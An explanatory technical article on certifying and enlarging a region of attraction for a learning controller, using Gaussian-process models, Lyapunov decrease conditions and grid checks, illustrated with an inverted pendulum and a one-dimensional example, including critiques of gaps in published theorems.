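# Certifying and enlarging a region of attraction while a controller learns, with Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

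## What is a region of attraction, and what is needed to certify one?

A region of attraction is a set of states from which a controlled system converges to a chosen target state without ever leaving the set. Control engineers usually estimate such regions from a mathematical model of the machine. Because models are approximate, the estimated region can contain states from which the real machine never returns to the target. The problem is worse for a controller that learns by trial, because it has to try actions whose effects are not yet known, and a bad trial can crash a physical machine. One remedy, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Toronto worked out in 2016 and 2017, is to let the controller experiment only inside a region certified from measurements, and to enlarge that region as more measurements come in.

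### A pendulum past the point of no return

Take a rigid pendulum standing upside down on the shaft of a motor. Gravity tips it over, the motor pushes it back, and the motor's torque has a limit. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used a simulated pendulum of this kind as their test system. Its equation of motion is

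m l² ψ″ = M sin ψ − b ψ′ + u

where ψ is the angle from upright, ψ′ and ψ″ are its first and second rates of change, m is the mass, l the length, b the friction, u the motor torque, and M the product of mass, length and gravitational acceleration. When the pendulum is at rest, gravity turns it outward with a torque of M sin ψ, and the motor can push it back up only if its largest torque exceeds that. The critical angle is therefore the one at which sin ψ equals the largest torque divided by M. A motor that can supply half of M loses the pendulum at 30 degrees. Past that angle it falls, whatever the controller does, and a learner that explores by trying torques at random will get there sooner or later.

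The line moves if the pendulum is moving. One that is already swinging outward is lost at a smaller angle, and one that is swinging back may still make it from a larger angle. This is why the angle alone is not enough to describe the situation. The state, written x, has to hold everything that determines what happens next, which here means the angle and the angular velocity. The action u is what the controller chooses, the torque. Time runs in short steps, and the dynamics f give the next state from the present state and action:

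x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A policy π, also called a controller, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), in which the starting state determines all later states. By convention the target state is the origin, x = 0, which for the pendulum means upright and still.

A region of attraction depends on both the dynamics and the policy. If a policy never uses more than a tenth of the available torque, its region is much smaller than the motor would allow. So when a learner changes its policy, it also changes the set of states in which it is safe, and therefore the states in which it may collect data.

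Safety here means that the system can still return to its equilibrium, which is stricter than having avoided damage so far. The pendulum with the half-strength motor, at rest at 35 degrees, has not hit anything, so it satisfies a rule that only forbids contact with the floor, but it is already certain to fall. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should always be able to get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. Some earlier methods for safe learning relied on a backup policy that was safe everywhere, without explaining how to find one. Inside a region of attraction, the current policy serves as the backup because it brings the system back to equilibrium. The learner can therefore try an unusual action as long as the next state is still inside the region.

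The definition guarantees that trajectories starting in the region stay inside it and converge to the equilibrium, but it puts no other condition on their path. If the region includes a state that is unacceptable for another reason, for example because an obstacle is there, an engineer has to exclude that state separately.

### One step instead of a whole trajectory

Checking the definition directly is hopeless. There are infinitely many starting states, each trajectory runs forever, and if the dynamics are uncertain the prediction error builds up at every step. A Lyapunov function gets around all of this. It is a function v that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, something like the height of a bowl with the target at the bottom. The level set V(c) is the set of all states at which v is at most c, so it is the bowl filled up to height c. The decrease condition is

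v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

and the theorem is that if this holds at every state of V(c) other than the target itself, then V(c) is a region of attraction.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives a short proof for systems that move in steps. If v is at most c now, it is below c after every later step, so the state never leaves the region. Because v keeps falling and cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit a. Suppose a were positive. Then the state would always remain in the set where v lies between a and c. This set is closed and bounded, and the amount by which v falls in one step is continuous and positive on it, so that amount has a minimum γ above zero. Each step would then lower v by at least γ, and v would drop below a after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. So v tends to zero, and the state converges to the target because v is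 zero only there.

A made-up system with a single number as its state illustrates the condition. Let the closed loop be x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5x³, and take v(x) = x². For nonzero x, the next state is closer to zero than the present one exactly when 0.5 + 0.5x² is less than 1, which means x lies between −1 and 1. From 0.9 the system goes to 0.81 and then to 0.68, while from 1.1 it goes to 1.22 and keeps growing. The inequality looks only one step ahead, but it proves that every trajectory starting between −1 and 1 converges to zero, without anyone having to compute those trajectories.

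The one-step form also suits learning because each measurement records a state, the action taken and the state that followed. A model fitted to such data is most accurate one step ahead, and the theorem requires no prediction beyond that.

The condition has to hold throughout the level set, so a single state at height 3 that violates it rules out every c of 3 or more. Smaller level sets lie inside larger ones, so if one value of c passes, every smaller value does too. A program can therefore find the largest passing value by repeatedly halving an interval. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026), whose title calls the region a basin of attraction, still uses this search. It also uses the fact that the union of two certified sets is certified, so several Lyapunov functions can each contribute part of the certified region.

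Finding v is a separate and harder problem. For mechanical systems, the total energy is a natural Lyapunov candidate, meaning a proposed function that has not yet been proved to decrease. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theory that v is given.

### Learning what the model leaves out

With v and π in hand, the only unknown in the decrease condition is f. Engineers are rarely ignorant of f altogether, since they know the laws of mechanics and have a rough idea of masses and lengths. So the method splits the dynamics into two parts:

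f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

Here h is the known prior model and g is its unknown error. For the pendulum, h might be a simplified equation with the wrong mass and no friction, and g would then be the difference between the true dynamics and that equation. To learn about g, the learner drives the system to a state, takes an action, measures the next state with some noise, and subtracts the prediction of h.

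Gaussian-process regression uses such measurements to estimate g at every other input, with an uncertainty for each estimate. It treats the values g(z), where z is a state and an action together, as random quantities, any finite number of which follow a joint normal distribution. The engineer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which is the covariance between g(z) and g(z′). This covariance is typically high when the two inputs are close together and near zero when they are far apart, so a measurement at one input also informs the estimates at nearby inputs.

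Suppose there are n measurements. Collect the measured errors of the prior model in a list y_n, the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs in a matrix K_n, and the kernel values between a new input z and the measured ones in a list k_n(z). Conditioning the normal distribution on the data gives

μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ² I)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ² I)⁻¹ k_n(z)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. The first formula is the posterior mean, a weighted sum of the measured errors. The prediction of the next state is h(z) + μ_n(z). The second is the posterior variance. It starts from the variance before any data, k(z, z), and subtracts whatever the measurements account for. Its square root σ_n(z) is the model's standard deviation, which one should not confuse with the noise level σ.

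For example, suppose there is one measurement, with k(z, z) = 1 and σ = 0.1. At the measured input, the mean is 0.99 times the measured error and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.10. At an input whose covariance with the measured one is 0.5, the mean is half the measured error and the standard deviation is still 0.87. Far from the measured input, the mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1. The model's uncertainty is low only near its data, which is the property a safe learner needs.

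The second formula does not contain the measured values y_n, so a program can compute in advance how much a measurement at a given place would reduce the uncertainty, which helps in deciding where to measure next. For a state with several components, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the component's index as an additional input to the same Gaussian process and add up the components' standard deviations.

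### What one has to assume

None of this would work for arbitrary dynamics, because if the slightest change of action could produce a completely different motion, we could learn nothing from measurements about untried inputs.

The basic assumption is therefore Lipschitz continuity. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Berkenkamp and colleagues require Lipschitz continuity of h, of g and of every policy the learner may choose, which can include some types of neural network. This assumption allows conclusions about states nobody has visited. In particular, checking a finite grid of states with some margin is enough.

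The statistical part needs a more specific assumption, a bound B_g on the norm of g in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, g(z) = α₁k(z₁, z) + α₂k(z₂, z) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a function is the sum of α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs i and j. A function has a large norm if it needs large weights, because it takes large values or varies faster than the kernel does. The size of g(z) is at most the norm times the square root of k(z, z), so with k(z, z) = 1, a bound of B_g = 1 implies that the prior model is nowhere wrong by more than one unit. The true g is a fixed function, not a random draw from the Gaussian process, which is used only for calculation. Without some limit on the complexity of g, the error bars would therefore not be guaranteed to contain it.

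The measurement noise must also be σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more frequent than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Noise that always stays between −σ and σ satisfies this condition. The condition keeps a few extreme readings from distorting the model much. The theory assumes that the motion itself is deterministic, so it doesn't cover a pendulum in gusty wind. It also requires that the learner can observe the whole state.

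Finally, the learner needs an initial policy π₀ that brings the system back to the target from some small set of states. Without one, it could not safely take even its first measurement. An engineer can usually design π₀ from h, because most models are accurate near the target, but they get worse further out, so π₀ may be unsafe there. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, which keeps one policy fixed throughout, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) explicitly require the target to be an equilibrium of the true system, not just of the model. If the unknown error pushes the state away from the origin, one can prove at most that the state stays nearby.

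### How wide the interval must be

The remaining question is how many standard deviations to allow on either side of the mean. The number is called the confidence multiplier, β_n, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set it in 2017 to

β_n = B_g + 4σ √(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and γ_n is the information capacity, the most information about g that n measurements could give, wherever they are taken. If B_g = 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ_n = 10, then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, the sum under the square root is about 14.0, and β_n is about 1 + 0.4 × 3.74, or 2.5. With probability at least 0.95, the true next state then lies within 2.5 model standard deviations of the predicted one.

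The multiplier in the formula depends more on B_g than on the failure probability. Cutting the failure probability from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the multiplier only from 2.5 to 2.7, while raising B_g from 1 to 5 raises it to 6.5. The information capacity grows with n, though more slowly than n for the common kernels, so the multiplier rises slowly while the standard deviation near the data falls.

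The interval is useful because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true dynamics at all states, for all actions and after every number of measurements simultaneously. An ordinary 95 percent interval covers only one point. If we check a thousand states with such intervals, on average fifty will miss, but the Lyapunov theorem does not allow a single failure inside the level set. The guarantee must also hold after every number of measurements because the learner chooses each measurement based on the earlier ones and may stop at any time. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) emphasise in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the probability refers to the noise. The dynamics are fixed, and for δ = 0.05, the noise may be misleading enough in up to 5 percent of possible runs to make an interval wrong somewhere. They also point out that the guarantee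 assumes the correct kernel, while practitioners usually tune the kernel to the same data.

A bound this strong used to require a much larger multiplier. The 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues had to use an older result, in which the multiplier is the square root of 2B_g + 300 γ_n ln³(n/δ), or about 990 with the numbers above and fifty measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) improved the bound in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, a paper on repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.

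The figure of 2.5 is nevertheless too low under a strict reading of Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, which they prove for a regression that adds slightly more than 1 to the diagonal of K_n, however small the real noise. The 2017 control paper adds σ² instead, which is 0.01 in the example. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) contains a version of the bound that allows any added value λ and, for λ below 1, divides the noise term by √λ. With λ = σ² the multiplier becomes at most B_g + √(2γ_n + 2 ln(1/δ)), which here is 6.1. (Once σ exceeds about 0.35, the factor 4 in the 2017 formula is large enough to cover this correction.) One could instead run the regression with λ near 1, but a single measurement would then leave a standard deviation of 0.71 at its own input instead of 0.10. The logic of the certificate holds in both cases, but the intervals are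 wider and the certified region smaller than the printed formula gives.

B_g is a more serious difficulty. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call the assumption of a known bound a severe limitation, because they see no way at present to derive one from what engineers typically know about a machine. They study the tuning of controller parameters by trial, which uses the same intervals, and in their experiments an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. They also report that most implementations replace the formula for the multiplier with a constant, usually 2, which loses the guarantee. To avoid needing the norm bound, they base safety on only a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, since an engineer can get a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a good simulator. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues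 (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee on the estimate, and have tried their method on a real inverted pendulum.

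## How do measurements certify a region for a fixed controller?

Valid intervals for the dynamics do not certify anything yet, because the decrease condition is about the Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues made the connection in 2016 for a fixed policy. Their system moves in continuous time, so the dynamics give the rate of change of the state, x′, instead of the next state:

x′ = h(x, π(x)) + g(x, π(x))

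The prior model h and its error g are now also rates. With the policy fixed, they depend only on the state, so we write them as h(x) and g(x).

### The rate of change of the Lyapunov function

In continuous time, the decrease condition requires v to have a negative rate of change, v′(x) < 0, at every state of the level set except the target. For a state with a single component, the chain rule gives

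v′(x) = s(x) (h(x) + g(x))

where s(x) is the slope of v at x. With several components there is one such product for each, and v′ is their sum. The engineer knows s and h. The unknown g is only multiplied by a known number and shifted by another, which makes v′ affine in g. A normally distributed quantity stays normal under these two operations, so v′ is itself a Gaussian process, with

mean: s(x) (h(x) + μ_n(x))

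standard deviation: |s(x)| σ_n(x)

and the upper end of its confidence interval is

u_n(x) = s(x) (h(x) + μ_n(x)) + β_n |s(x)| σ_n(x)

The interval for g holds at all states simultaneously, so this bound does too. If u_n is negative everywhere in a level set except at the target, the level set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

Take v(x) = x² and a policy for which the prior model predicts x′ = −x. At x = 0.5, the slope of v is 1 and the prior model gives x′ = −0.5. Suppose the model error estimated from the data is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then v′ has mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. With a multiplier of 2, its upper bound is −0.1, so v is certified to fall there. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the upper bound would be +0.1, and v would probably still fall there, but the bound would not certify it.

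The pendulum's angle changes at the rate of the angular velocity by definition, so the code for the 2016 experiment, which notebook.community hosts as *inverted pendulum*, learns only the error in the acceleration. In v′, this error is multiplied by the slope of v in the velocity direction. For a quadratic v, that slope is zero along a line through the origin, so errors in the predicted acceleration don't affect v′ on that line.

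Berkenkamp and colleagues check the bound on a grid and require u_n(x) < −Lτ at every grid point, where L is a Lipschitz constant of v′ and τ is the grid constant. The margin Lτ allows for the rise of v′ between grid points. Near the target, v′ tends to zero, so the condition fails there however good the data are. The algorithm as printed does not exempt these states, so it rejects every level set that contains a grid point at the target. The code counts the grid points of the initial safe set S₀ as passed, which is legitimate because the theory assumes that v falls in S₀.

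The affine form also allows a check without a grid. If the kernel is polynomial, the model's mean and variance are polynomials too, and a program can try to write the decrease in the Lyapunov function as a sum of squares, which is never negative. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) uses this method and requires a decrease at every state in the region except the origin, for every model error within the interval.

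### Growing the region without touching the controller

The 2016 algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The program finds the largest c for which u_n(x) < −Lτ at every grid point of V(c), with the exception for S₀ just described.
2. It joins V(c) to S₀. The union is the certified region.
3. Inside this region it selects the state with the largest standard deviation σ_n.
4. The learner drives the system to that state, applies the policy's action, measures the rate of change and adds the result to the Gaussian process.

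Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that a method exists for driving the system to the selected state. Almost any method will do if it switches back to π at the edge of the certified region. Some states may still be unreachable, so in practice the learner has to choose among those it can reach safely. It also needs measurements of x′, which real sensors rarely provide, so one would approximate x′ from successive states.

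The true region of attraction stays the same because neither the dynamics nor the policy changes. The certified region can grow because it also depends on σ_n. Suppose the earlier state x = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an upper bound of +0.1, lies just outside the certified region. The learner is not allowed to go there, but it can measure at a state just inside. If the model errors at the two states have a correlation of 0.9 and the noise is negligible, this measurement cuts the standard deviation at 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.087. If the mean does not change, the upper bound drops to −0.13. The state then passes if the required margin is smaller than 0.13, and once the states around it pass too, the learner can measure there and repeat the process further out. If the prior model was too optimistic, the data raise the mean of v′, and the region may stop growing or even shrink.

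Measuring at the most uncertain state is simple but wasteful, because much of the interior has already passed the check. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the learner can limit its measurements to states near the boundary without losing the guarantees.

### How much of the region it finds

For a variant of the loop they prove that the growth does not stall early. In this variant the program intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so a state that has passed once cannot fail later. A grid point x joins only if some point z in the present region satisfies

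u_n(z) + L |x − z| < −Lτ

that is, if v falls so fast at z that it must still fall at x. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare the result with a hypothetical learner that knows v′ everywhere up to an error ε and extends S₀ by the same rule until no further point qualifies. With probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of measurements n\* the certified region contains everything that this learner would certify. It never contains more than a learner with ε = 0 would certify. That is still less than the true region of attraction, because the given v fixes the shape of the level sets and the margin remains.

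The number n\* is the smallest n that satisfies

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≥ C s² (N + 1) / ε²

where s bounds the slope of v, N is the number of grid points that the learner with ε = 0 would certify, and C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²). Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large. With the 2016 multiplier, which itself contains γ_n, such an n is only certain to exist if γ_n grows more slowly than roughly the square root of n, and not every kernel has that property.

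Even when n\* exists, it is enormous. With the earlier values of σ = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and a multiplier of 990, and with s = 1, ε = 0.1 and a region of 10,000 grid points, the formula gives more than ten trillion measurements. The theorem is useful because it guarantees that the learner doesn't get stuck in a small region for lack of the right data, but it doesn't usefully predict how long an experiment will take.

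### The simulated pendulum

The 2016 experiment used 100 measurements. The pendulum had a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.05 N·m·s/rad, and the torque limit made recovery impossible beyond 30 degrees. The prior model was a linear approximation around the upright position that left out friction and used a mass 0.05 kg too low. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this model to compute a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller whose torque is a weighted sum of angle and velocity. The same computation yields a quadratic v, whose level sets are ellipses. The initial safe set covered angles up to 5 degrees and velocities up to 10 degrees per second. The kernel was the product of a linear and a Matérn kernel, which describes model errors that are zero at the target and may grow in proportion to the distance from it.

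With the prior model alone, the certified ellipse would have been larger than the true one and would have included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the learned ellipse lay inside the true one and was visibly smaller. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin Lτ, although the grid was already fine, with τ = 0.002 in rescaled units and about 250,000 points. They plot all three ellipses but do not report what share of the true region the algorithm recovered.

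The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem it illustrates. It fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of the theoretical value, and it used a separate Lipschitz constant for each state because a single one would have been too pessimistic. According to the code on notebook.community, the program computed noiseless measurements directly from the true equations at whatever state it selected, without having to steer the pendulum there. The experiment therefore tests whether the ellipse is a sound estimate, but not whether a real pendulum could be steered to the selected states without falling.

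### The discrete-time interval

Most digital controllers act at fixed intervals, and a discrete-time version needs only measured states, not their rates of change. But v now applies to the next state, which is uncertain. If the next state is normally distributed and v(x) = x², for example, then v of the next state is not normally distributed. In 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues left this case to approximate methods.

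The 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues avoids computing the distribution. With the stated probability, the true next state lies within β_n σ_n of the predicted one, and v changes by at most L_v, its Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. So v at the next state lies in the interval

v(h(x) + μ_n(x)) ± L_v β_n σ_n(x)

where h + μ_n is now a prediction of the next state. The decrease condition holds at x if the upper end is below v(x), and at grid points the program again demands an additional margin. The argument does not depend on normal distributions. Any statistical model will do if its intervals contain the true dynamics at all states and actions simultaneously.

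The interval is wider than necessary because the uncertainty is multiplied by the steepest slope of v anywhere, whereas the affine case uses the slope at the current state. Let v(x) = x² on the states from −1 to 1, so that L_v = 2. Suppose the system is at 0.3, where v is 0.09, the model predicts 0.1 for the next state, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the multiplier is 2. The next state then lies between 0 and 0.2, so v will be at most 0.04, well below 0.09. But the formula gives an upper end of 0.01 + 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.21, and the state fails. With the steepest slope between 0 and 0.2, which is 0.4, the upper end is 0.05 and the state passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues also use local constants in their 2017 experiment.

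The discrete-time bound is also looser because it adds up the components' standard deviations and multiplies the sum by the largest slope of v. In continuous time, each component's uncertainty is weighted by the slope of v in that component's direction, so the pendulum's acceleration error has no effect along the line where that slope is zero. Both sources of looseness shrink with σ_n, so the main drawback of the discrete form is that it needs more measurements.

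### A system that is random at every step

Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Forward Models*, also start from a fixed controller and a Gaussian process, but they analyse the model rather than the real system it represents. They treat two cases.

In one analysis, Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues take the model's mean prediction as the next state. The closed-loop system is then deterministic, and they look for the largest ball around the target in which every step reduces the distance to the target by at least a fixed factor. They don't search for a polynomial Lyapunov function because, according to their 2017 sequel, *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Dynamics*, the mean contains so many non-polynomial terms with common kernels that the sum-of-squares problem becomes too large. On a pendulum and an underpowered car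 on a hill, the certified ball was smaller than the region in which simulated runs converged, partly because it excludes trajectories that move away from the target before returning. The result doesn't account for σ_n, so it covers the real machine only to the extent that the mean is accurate.

In the other case, the system draws each next state at random from the model's normal distribution. Every step then has some chance of a jump to any distance, so the system will eventually leave any bounded region. Vinogradska and colleagues therefore look for the states from which the system will be in a target region after T steps with probability at least 1 − λ. After the first step, the distribution of the state is no longer normal, and the integral that gives the next distribution has no closed form. They approximate it by numerical quadrature, a weighted sum over fixed points in the state space.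 Each point contributes a fixed normal distribution, so each further step only updates the weights, by a matrix multiplication. They then subtract a bound on the accumulated error from the resulting probability.

For the car, 1.2 seconds ahead, the approximation closely matched extensive random sampling, whereas the usual method of fitting a single normal distribution put most of the probability where sampling found little. But the error bound grows exponentially with the horizon T, and for the 100 seconds used in the experiments, the quadrature it requires was too fine to compute. The regions shown for that horizon therefore agree with sampling but are not certified. An ICML reviewer of *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Forward Models* called the algorithm "of debatable use in practice".

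Berkenkamp and colleagues ask from which states a machine with fixed but unknown dynamics returns to its target for good. If the confidence interval is right, every trajectory from the region returns. Vinogradska and colleagues ask how likely a randomly moving system is to have arrived by a given time, and even with a perfect model up to a fraction λ of the runs may fail. The difference matters when the model is uncertain because the dynamics are unknown, not because they are random. In lecture slides, Berkenkamp stresses that the transitions of an unknown but fixed system are correlated. If the motor is weaker than the model assumes, it is too weak at every step. Independent draws would make it too weak at some steps and too strong at others, so the errors would partly cancel. A high probability of arrival in the random system therefore does not certify the real one.

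## Why is it enough to check a finite grid of states?

The Lyapunov theorem requires v to fall at every state of a level set, but a computer can evaluate a model at only finitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require v to fall by more than a margin at each grid point. Lipschitz continuity then guarantees that v also falls at every state nearby. The proof is short, but it fails close to the target and along the outer edge of the level set, and the theorem as printed in 2017 needs a repair in both places.

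### From a grid point to its neighbours

Lay a grid over the state space so that every state x has a grid point p within distance τ. Distance here means the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences of the components. Write f(x) for the true next state under the policy π, and m(p) for the next state that the model predicts at p. The program can compute the predicted change at the grid point, v(m(p)) − v(p). The theorem is about the true change at x, which is v(f(x)) − v(x). The predicted change minus the true one is

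[v(m(p)) − v(f(p))] + [v(f(p)) − v(f(x))] + [v(x) − v(p)]

because the two terms v(f(p)) cancel. Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues bounds each bracket separately.

The bracket v(m(p)) − v(f(p)) is the model error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most L_v β_n σ_n(p), where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. This bound is half the width of the discrete-time interval for v.

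The bracket v(f(p)) − v(f(x)) is the difference in v between the next states reached from p and x. These two starting states are at most τ apart, so the policy's actions at them differ by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. In the 1-norm these distances add, so the inputs to the dynamics differ by at most (L_π + 1) τ. The dynamics multiply this difference by at most L_f, and v multiplies the result by at most L_v, so the bracket is at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ.

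That leaves v(x) − v(p), the movement of the present state, which is at most L_v τ. Altogether the predicted change at p and the true change at x differ by at most

L_v β_n σ_n(p) + K τ, where K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

Now let u_n(p) = v(m(p)) + L_v β_n σ_n(p), the upper end of the interval for v at the next state. The bound then becomes

v(f(x)) − v(x) ≤ u_n(p) − v(p) + K τ

and the right-hand side is negative whenever

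u_n(p) < v(p) − K τ

This is the test in Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper. If a grid point passes, the decrease condition holds for every state within distance τ of it. When such points cover a whole level set, that set is a region of attraction.

More measurements reduce σ_n and a finer grid reduces τ, so the two sources of error can be reduced separately. The program needs no grid over the actions, since the policy supplies one action for each state, but K then includes the factor L_π + 1. With L_v = L_f = 2, K is 6 for a policy that always takes the same action and 26 for one that changes its action by five units per unit of distance between states.

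The constant L_f is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the prior model h and its error g. An engineer can compute the constant for h. The constant for g follows from the norm bound, because a function with norm at most B_g changes by at most B_g √(k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′)) between inputs z and z′. For the common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|z − z′|² / 2ℓ²), the square root is at most |z − z′|/ℓ, so each component of g has a Lipschitz constant of at most B_g/ℓ. With B_g = 1 and a length scale ℓ of 0.5, this bound is 2. Setting B_g too low therefore makes the intervals too narrow and the margin too small.

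The continuous-time margin Lτ comes from the same reasoning, applied to v′. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) define τ as twice the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point, so half of the margin they subtract is unnecessary.

Lipschitz continuity excludes systems that jump, such as a walking robot whose foot strikes the ground. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (Bobiti and Lazar, 2016) extends the argument to jumping systems with known dynamics by adding the size of the jump to the margin.

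### The argument on a system with one state

The earlier example, x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v(x) = x², has the true region of attraction |x| < 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, the slope of v is at most 2 and the slope of the dynamics, 0.5 + 1.5x², is also at most 2. The policy is already part of the dynamics, so L_π = 0 and K = 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

In one step, v decreases by x² − (0.5x + 0.5x³)². Suppose the model's mean is exactly right and β_n σ_n is the same everywhere. A grid point then passes if this decrease exceeds 6τ + 2β_n σ_n, which gives the following ranges.

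| τ | β_n σ_n | fall in v required | grid points that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.090 < \|x\| < 0.997 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.188 < \|x\| < 0.986 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.292 < \|x\| < 0.967 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.341 < \|x\| < 0.954 |

The largest fall at any state is 0.22, at |x| = 0.73. Once 6τ + 2β_n σ_n reaches 0.22, no grid point passes. Even with a perfect model (σ_n = 0), this happens at τ = 0.037, so a coarse grid can fail to certify anything about a system that is stable on the whole interval.

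The bound is also loose in the middle of the interval. Going from the grid point 0.5 to the state 0.501 raises v at the next state by 0.00055, where the bound allows for 0.004, and raises v at the present state by 0.0010, where the bound allows for 0.002. Because both values rise, the changes partly cancel, and the fall in v differs by only 0.00045. The margin of 0.006 is 13 times as large because it is calculated for the steepest place on the interval, with no cancellation between the two changes.

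### The hole at the target

All four rows of the table leave out the states near zero, and a finer grid shrinks this gap but does not close it. The test requires u_n(p) to be less than v(p) − Kτ. Since u_n(p) is an upper bound on a value of v, and v is never negative, the test fails wherever v(p) is at most Kτ, however stable the system is. With τ = 0.001 and a perfect model, all grid points with |x| up to 0.077 fail for this reason. Points with |x| between 0.077 and 0.090 also fail, because v is still positive at the next state.

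This hole shrinks slowly as the grid gets finer. Near zero, v falls by about 0.75x² per step, so a grid point passes only if x² exceeds about 8τ. The hole's radius is therefore proportional to the square root of τ, and halving it takes a grid four times as fine. The gap at the outer end of the region is only about 3τ wide, so it shrinks in proportion to τ.

Every level set contains the target, so the hole affects all of them. The 2017 theorem exempts the target but none of the states around it. Read literally, its condition fails for every level set large enough to contain a few grid points. Splitting the cells near the target doesn't help. Bobiti and Lazar, who refine their grid wherever a test fails, observe that the inequality can never hold at the target, because the change in v is zero there while the margin is positive, so their program always returns a ring around the target.

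Every trajectory that starts in the level set still reaches the hole after finitely many steps, because v falls by at least some fixed amount at every step in the ring. In the example with τ = 0.001, a perfect model and grid points at the multiples of 0.002, the trajectory then never leaves the hole. The outermost grid point that fails is 0.088, and the next state from there has v = 0.002. For any other state in the same cell, v at the next state is larger by at most L_v L_f τ = 0.004. So from anywhere in the hole the system moves to a state with v of at most 0.006, which means |x| is below 0.08, and the hole extends to 0.089.

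The grid check doesn't prove convergence to zero. We can alter the example so that states with |x| up to 0.04 stay where they are, states with |x| between 0.04 and 0.0795 move to 0.04 or −0.04, whichever is on their side, and all others move as before. The Lipschitz constants are unchanged, and the same grid points pass and fail, but a trajectory that starts at 0.03 stays there forever. From the grid alone, we can conclude only that the system arrives near the target and remains there. Bobiti and Lazar give the general condition for this weaker result, that one step from the hole must always lead back into the hole or into the certified ring.

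For a pendulum, the weaker result means that it comes within a small angle of upright and stays within that angle, though it may keep swaying. Control theorists call this practical stability, and it is the stated goal of some work. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a neural network can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions outside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the target, and claims only practical stability at the target itself.

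### The initial safe set and its starting interval

Proving convergence to the target requires separate knowledge about the hole, the set of states whose grid points fail the check. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, this knowledge comes from the initial safe set S₀, where the initial policy π₀ is known to work. The grid must therefore be fine enough for the hole to fit inside S₀.

The 2017 paper builds S₀ into the confidence intervals in a way that is wrong near the target. The learner intersects each new interval for v at the next state with all earlier ones. For pairs of a state and an action in S₀, the initial interval is (−∞, v(x) − Kτ), so these pairs pass from the start. But where v(x) is below Kτ, this interval contains only negative numbers, and v is never negative. In the example with τ = 0.001, at x = 0.05, the interval ends at −0.0035, while v at the next state is 0.0006.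 The corollary that all the intervals contain the true values with probability 1 − δ is therefore false at such states, whatever the data.

The 2016 paper starts from the weaker claim that v′ is negative in S₀, which it already assumes everywhere except at the target itself. The 2017 paper assumes only that π₀ brings the system back from S₀, and v may rise for a while on the way. An appendix to the 2017 paper even mentions initial policies that are safe but lack the strict decrease. The starting interval implies a decrease that these policies need not have.

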